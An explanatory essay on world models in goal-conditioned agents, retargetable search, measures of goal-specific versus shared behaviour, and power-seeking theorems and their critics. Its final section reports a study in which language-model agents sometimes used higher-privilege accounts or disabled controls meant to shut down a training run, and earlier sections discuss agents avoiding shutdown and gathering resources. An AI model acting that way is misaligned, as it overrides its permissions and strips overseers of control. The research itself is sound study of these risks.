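*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The policy may choose at random, provided that the allowed shortfall δ is below one half, because an agent allowed a larger shortfall could flip a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing. The agent may also see only part of the state, or none of it.

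Surprisingly, the result extends to agents that can't tell which state they are in. This works because the goals have no deadline. After choosing its bet, the robot can wander at random until it happens to have pressed the buzzer 100 times, and it may win without knowing it. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the dynamics, so nobody could recover the dynamics from the policy. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

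Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic policies. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences, such as the gate opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row.

The assumption of competence at every goal is harder to relax. The value-learning policy that never reached goal 2 in the maze has a δ of 1 for that goal, which makes the bound infinite. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is partly unavoidable. If a deterministic policy without memory is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short by more than δ on some long enough goal. Small shortfalls multiply over many steps, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best one to complete each step is only half as likely to complete 69 steps in a row.

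Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and an agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often went round in circles. Certification requires knowing the true probability of each transition beforehand, so it can be used to audit an agent but not to learn about an unfamiliar world.

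### Whether predictor and policy are separate parts

These theorems suggest that the four parts of a planner are harder to separate than the description implies. A goal-conditioned policy that is good at a wide range of long tasks contains the information in the outcome predictor, whether or not the designer supplied one. Richens and colleagues note that this does not show how the agent uses the information, or that it plans. The Sokoban network is a small real example, since the weights that build its routes also encode how boxes move.

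A policy for a single objective contains far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that if every environment is equally likely beforehand, an optimal deterministic policy for one reward function reveals exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits about its environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, enough to name the best action in each state. The environment itself has 1,900 independent probabilities. So for a policy trained on one objective, predictor and policy remain very different things.

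Conversely, a perfect predictor determines the best policy for every goal, but finding that policy can take an impractically long search, as with the keypad lock. A general policy and an accurate predictor can therefore contain the same information but differ enormously in what they can do within a second. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning certain sets of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task. In practice, the search needed to use that knowledge can take too long.

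One network can also do both world modelling and policy learning. Zhu describes how both can be forms of conditional prediction. The network predicts the outcome from a situation and an action, and the action from a situation and a goal. The two predictions could still differ in quality. The robot in the four-room building might correctly predict that a particular door opens into the storeroom, because it has gone through that door by mistake, yet almost never suggest that door when asked to go to the storeroom.

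## The maze and the errand: whether proposals encode means or ends

A policy trained on many goals learns some things that help with all of them, such as which doors lead out of a building, and some that help with only one. If most of what it learns is shared across goals, the policy should lose little performance when the objective changes. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) that this is usually the case, and gives two main examples.

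Suppose a map of a maze shows a long wall with a single gap. Everyone who crosses from one side to the other has to use that gap, so marking it helps with any start on one side and any finish on the other. The talk *Mazes and Duality* suggests looking for such a barrier before trying to solve the maze.

The other is a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, but his calendar is nearly full, so he first finds a free hour and then picks a store close to where he will be. People with little free time can plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema the same way.

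Knowledge of this kind can greatly reduce search. Suppose the delivery robot's trip past twenty junctions always crosses the canal by the same bridge, after the tenth junction. The robot can look for a route to the bridge and then for a route onward, which means checking at most 3¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ = 118,098 sequences of turns instead of 3.5 billion. Knowing about the bridge reduces the search by almost 15 bits, and does so for any address ten junctions beyond it.

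### Heuristics from dropped constraints

Wentworth claims that heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, depend much more on the environment than on the objective. Physics, the law, money and the number of hours in a day constrain nearly every plan. He expects the same few constraints to be the limiting ones for many goals, so a heuristic that deals with them will be widely useful.

A planner can also generate heuristics for a new problem by relaxing it, which means ignoring most of the constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as a guide to the full one. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit. The search algorithm A* can use the length of that line as a rough estimate of the remaining distance when deciding which squares to explore next. LAMA, the conventional Sokoban planner, computes its heuristic in a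 similar way.

A search of this kind can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first search for a route to Sacramento, which is the same type of problem with a different destination. Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. He calls such a process retargetable.

If he is right, a planner's proposals can be competent and still work for new objectives. The planner would keep its knowledge of gaps and bridges when the objective changes, and relaxation would supply whatever else the new objective requires.

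### How far the sharing extends

Leon Lang qualified this in a comment on Wentworth's post, saying that heuristics seem independent of the goal at least among similar goals, such as reaching one city or another. Wentworth himself says that straight-line distance is not much use for moderating an online debate. The bridge helps the delivery robot reach addresses across the canal, but it doesn't help the robot inspect every street lamp on the depot's side.

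Lang also doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because something has to determine which constraints to drop. He pointed out that solving the easier problem usually still involves trying candidates. Wentworth replied that this is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones.

That reduction is possible when the planner can tell that it has solved each small problem. It can do this with the combination lock that clicks after every fifth digit, but not with the silent lock.

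A trained policy may not exploit the fact that its goals share an environment. In the OGBench maze, one method always reached one destination and never reached another. Wentworth's argument assumes that training covers a wide variety of problems, whereas MuZero and Reaper-1 each trained on a single way of scoring results. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that agents in the world keep meeting unfamiliar problems whose answers they could not have memorised, which favours general methods. That argument applies only to training processes that include such problems.

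### Whether training produces a general search

Wentworth was partly answering Ivan Vendrov, who argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that ordinary training will rarely produce a network that searches. Human programmers like writing programs that try every option because the code can be very short, but running them takes a lot of computation. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights of a network that can do only a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better first suggestion. Vendrov therefore expects something more like a loose collection of heuristics, for much the same reason that Millidge expects full flexibility to take a lot of computation.

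Some of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it for evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth uses it for any general method of getting from a goal to a plan. Vendrov also wrote that Wentworth's post had moved him substantially towards expecting networks to learn algorithms like A*, despite the extra computation, because general ways of producing heuristics exist. He thought the argument from recursive search applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected Wentworth's claim that training favours compact programs.

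The Sokoban network is a good test of these views. It is recurrent, and its varied levels resemble the randomised mazes that Vendrov had listed as a likely exception. It learned to search, but the only part of its goal that users can change without retraining is the position of the targets, which varied in training. A network can therefore learn a real search that is retargetable only in the ways its training required.

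### A test for shared structure

One can measure how much of a policy's behaviour is shared by holding the situation fixed and changing the goal. Let π_g be the policy's action probabilities for goal g, and let π̄ be their average over all the goals. The goal information in the action is

I(A; G | s) = Σ_g p(g) KL(π_g ‖ π̄)

where p(g) is how common goal g is in situation s. It is zero if the policy acts the same way whatever the goal. According to *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020), van Dijk and Polani first used this measure to regularise agents in 2011. *InfoBot* (2019) penalises it during training, so that an agent follows a default behaviour unless using the goal is worthwhile.

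The measure also divides up what the policy has learned, because

average of KL(π_g ‖ uniform) = KL(π̄ ‖ uniform) + I(A; G | s)

The left side measures how far the policy has moved from blind choice. The first term on the right is the part shared across goals, which we can provisionally call instrumental, and the second is the part specific to the goal.

Suppose a household robot runs four errands equally often: posting a parcel, buying milk, returning a library book and collecting a prescription. In the hall it can pick up one of eight objects, and it always takes the car keys. It then reaches a crossroads with four roads, two of which, the north and the south, lead to the town square. For the parcel and the milk it takes the north road with probability 0.9 and the south road with probability 0.1. For the other two errands these probabilities are swapped. The square has eight doors, and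 the robot always picks the correct door for its errand.

| Situation | Options | Shared bits | Goal-specific bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | 8 objects | 3 | 0 |
| Crossroads | 4 roads | 1 | 0.53 |
| Square | 8 doors | 1 | 2 |

Blind search would make the best three choices once in 256 attempts. A planner that drew from the average policy π̄, without using the errand, would make them once in eight, exactly the gain expected from five shared bits. With the errand as an input, the robot makes them nine times in ten.

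A simpler check uses only the probability of one action. The reasoning in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) implies that the goal information, in nats, is at least twice the variance of that probability across goals. For the north road, the variance is 0.16, so the lower bound is 0.32 nats, close to the true value of 0.37.

### What the test can get wrong

The division depends on which goals one compares. If the robot has to collect a cake from a bakery behind a fifth door, π̄ gives that door zero probability. The shared bit at the square encoded which doors earlier errands had used, so it was partly about ends.

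An end that never varied in training will also look like a means. If the delivery robot learned only from rushed trips, it hurries to every address, so hurrying will appear to be shared across goals in a test that changes only the address. The same goes for Reaper-1's preference for proofs with few steps. The test should therefore vary every part of the objective that someone might later want to change. If the policy has no input for one of those parts, testing it requires comparing separately trained policies.

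Low goal information can also mean that the policy is ignoring its goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, study policies trained by hindsight relabelling. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the goal information in the recorded actions never increases as the relabelled goals get further away.

In one of their examples, a robot has to put three objects in place, which it can do in six orders. If all six orders are equally common and the goal is the scene after the first move, the goal determines which object to move first, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. If the goal is the finished scene, it gives no information about the first move.

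For a common type of reinforcement learning, they also prove that

E[D²] ≤ E[Δ²]/(8α²) + I(A; G | S)

Here D is the distance between the policy used as the training target and the average behaviour in the data, Δ is the spread in estimated value between the best and worst actions, and α controls how strongly training keeps the policy near the data. With distant goals, any one action makes little difference to the outcome, so Δ shrinks. The policy then drifts towards taking the same actions whatever the goal.

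To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at various distances and then gave all of them nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies that imitated the recordings did much worse if their training goals had been distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected by the distance of their training goals. The researchers also measured how strongly small changes in the goal and in the current state affected the action. In both kinds of policy, training on more distant goals made the action less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was nearby. This change was in the predicted direction, although sensitivity is not an estimate of the goal information.

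The test therefore needs a second step, which uses the predictor to check whether an action that is the same for every goal helps with each of them. Taking the car keys would pass if the robot needs the car for all four errands.

### Power in the shared part

Taking the keys has zero goal information, so it is purely instrumental by this test, but it is not harmless, because it leaves the family without a car. Money, access, computing power and staying switched on are useful for many goals, so we should expect some of them in the shared part. Bostrom and others call this instrumental convergence.

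Changing the objective will not remove such a habit. A new scoring rule could penalise taking the keys, but the planner will still take them if every proposed plan begins that way.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical account of why options are so widely useful. They define the power of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

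V* is the highest value the agent can achieve from state s under a reward function R, γ is the discount, and the average runs over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down gets only one draw, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either can pick the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With nine such states, its power would be 9/10.

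Their main theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. They define "most" by shuffling rewards among states. In their small example, the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state in a room where the agent can stay makes entering that room better. So at least half of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown, if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), because the agent can stay permanently in any of four states and only one of them is shutdown.

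The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones.

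### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to inferring that AI systems will probably disempower humanity from the fact that power would help with many goals, which he does not deny. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe has to show both that agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree, and he thinks the theorems show neither.

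He also questions counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is now optimal for most reward functions. Either agents would go there and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike and counting them is a poor guide to its behaviour. I think this is a convincing objection to using the theorems as forecasts, because the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

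Thorstad's other objection is that shuffled values are not values an agent could easily have had. Someone who would help an old woman across the road might rate helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have been one. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although we want to know what happens given the choices designers will make.

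Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in at least some sense, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. If the household robot had to choose between the car keys and a library card, which one gave it more power would depend on the errands it cares about. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

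For learned proposals, the training record matters more than the number of reward functions. If the robot imitates a considerate family, it will probably leave the keys when someone else needs the car, because the people it learned from cared about more than their errands. If it learns by expert iteration and is scored only on finished errands, nothing discourages it from taking the keys every time.

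### Measurements in language-model agents

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether language-model agents take useful shortcuts of this kind. Each of seven office-style computing tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job from an account with higher privileges or disabling the controls that were about to shut down a training run. Each task had eight versions, which varied conditions such as monitoring, the stakes and whether the rules allowed the shortcut. The researchers scored the final state of the files and systems rather than the models' explanations, and made two corrections after reading the transcripts.

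Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of the 86, taking it in 17% of their runs, while the other eight took it in about 2% of theirs. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases. Differences in training probably matter a great deal, because we would expect shortcuts to be spread more evenly across models if they came from the structure of the environment alone.

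Blocking the official procedure raised the rate the most, by 15.7 percentage points over the standard version. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the agents mostly took shortcuts because they needed them to finish the task, not out of a fixed habit. The researchers caution that the behaviour need not involve strategic planning against human interests.

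Earlier tests found much higher rates of resistance to shutdown, but follow-up work traced much of that resistance to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording. The newer test varies how useful the shortcut is but keeps each task's final goal the same. Measuring the part shared across goals directly would require giving the same agent many different goals in the same office and counting how often it tried to use the privileged account.
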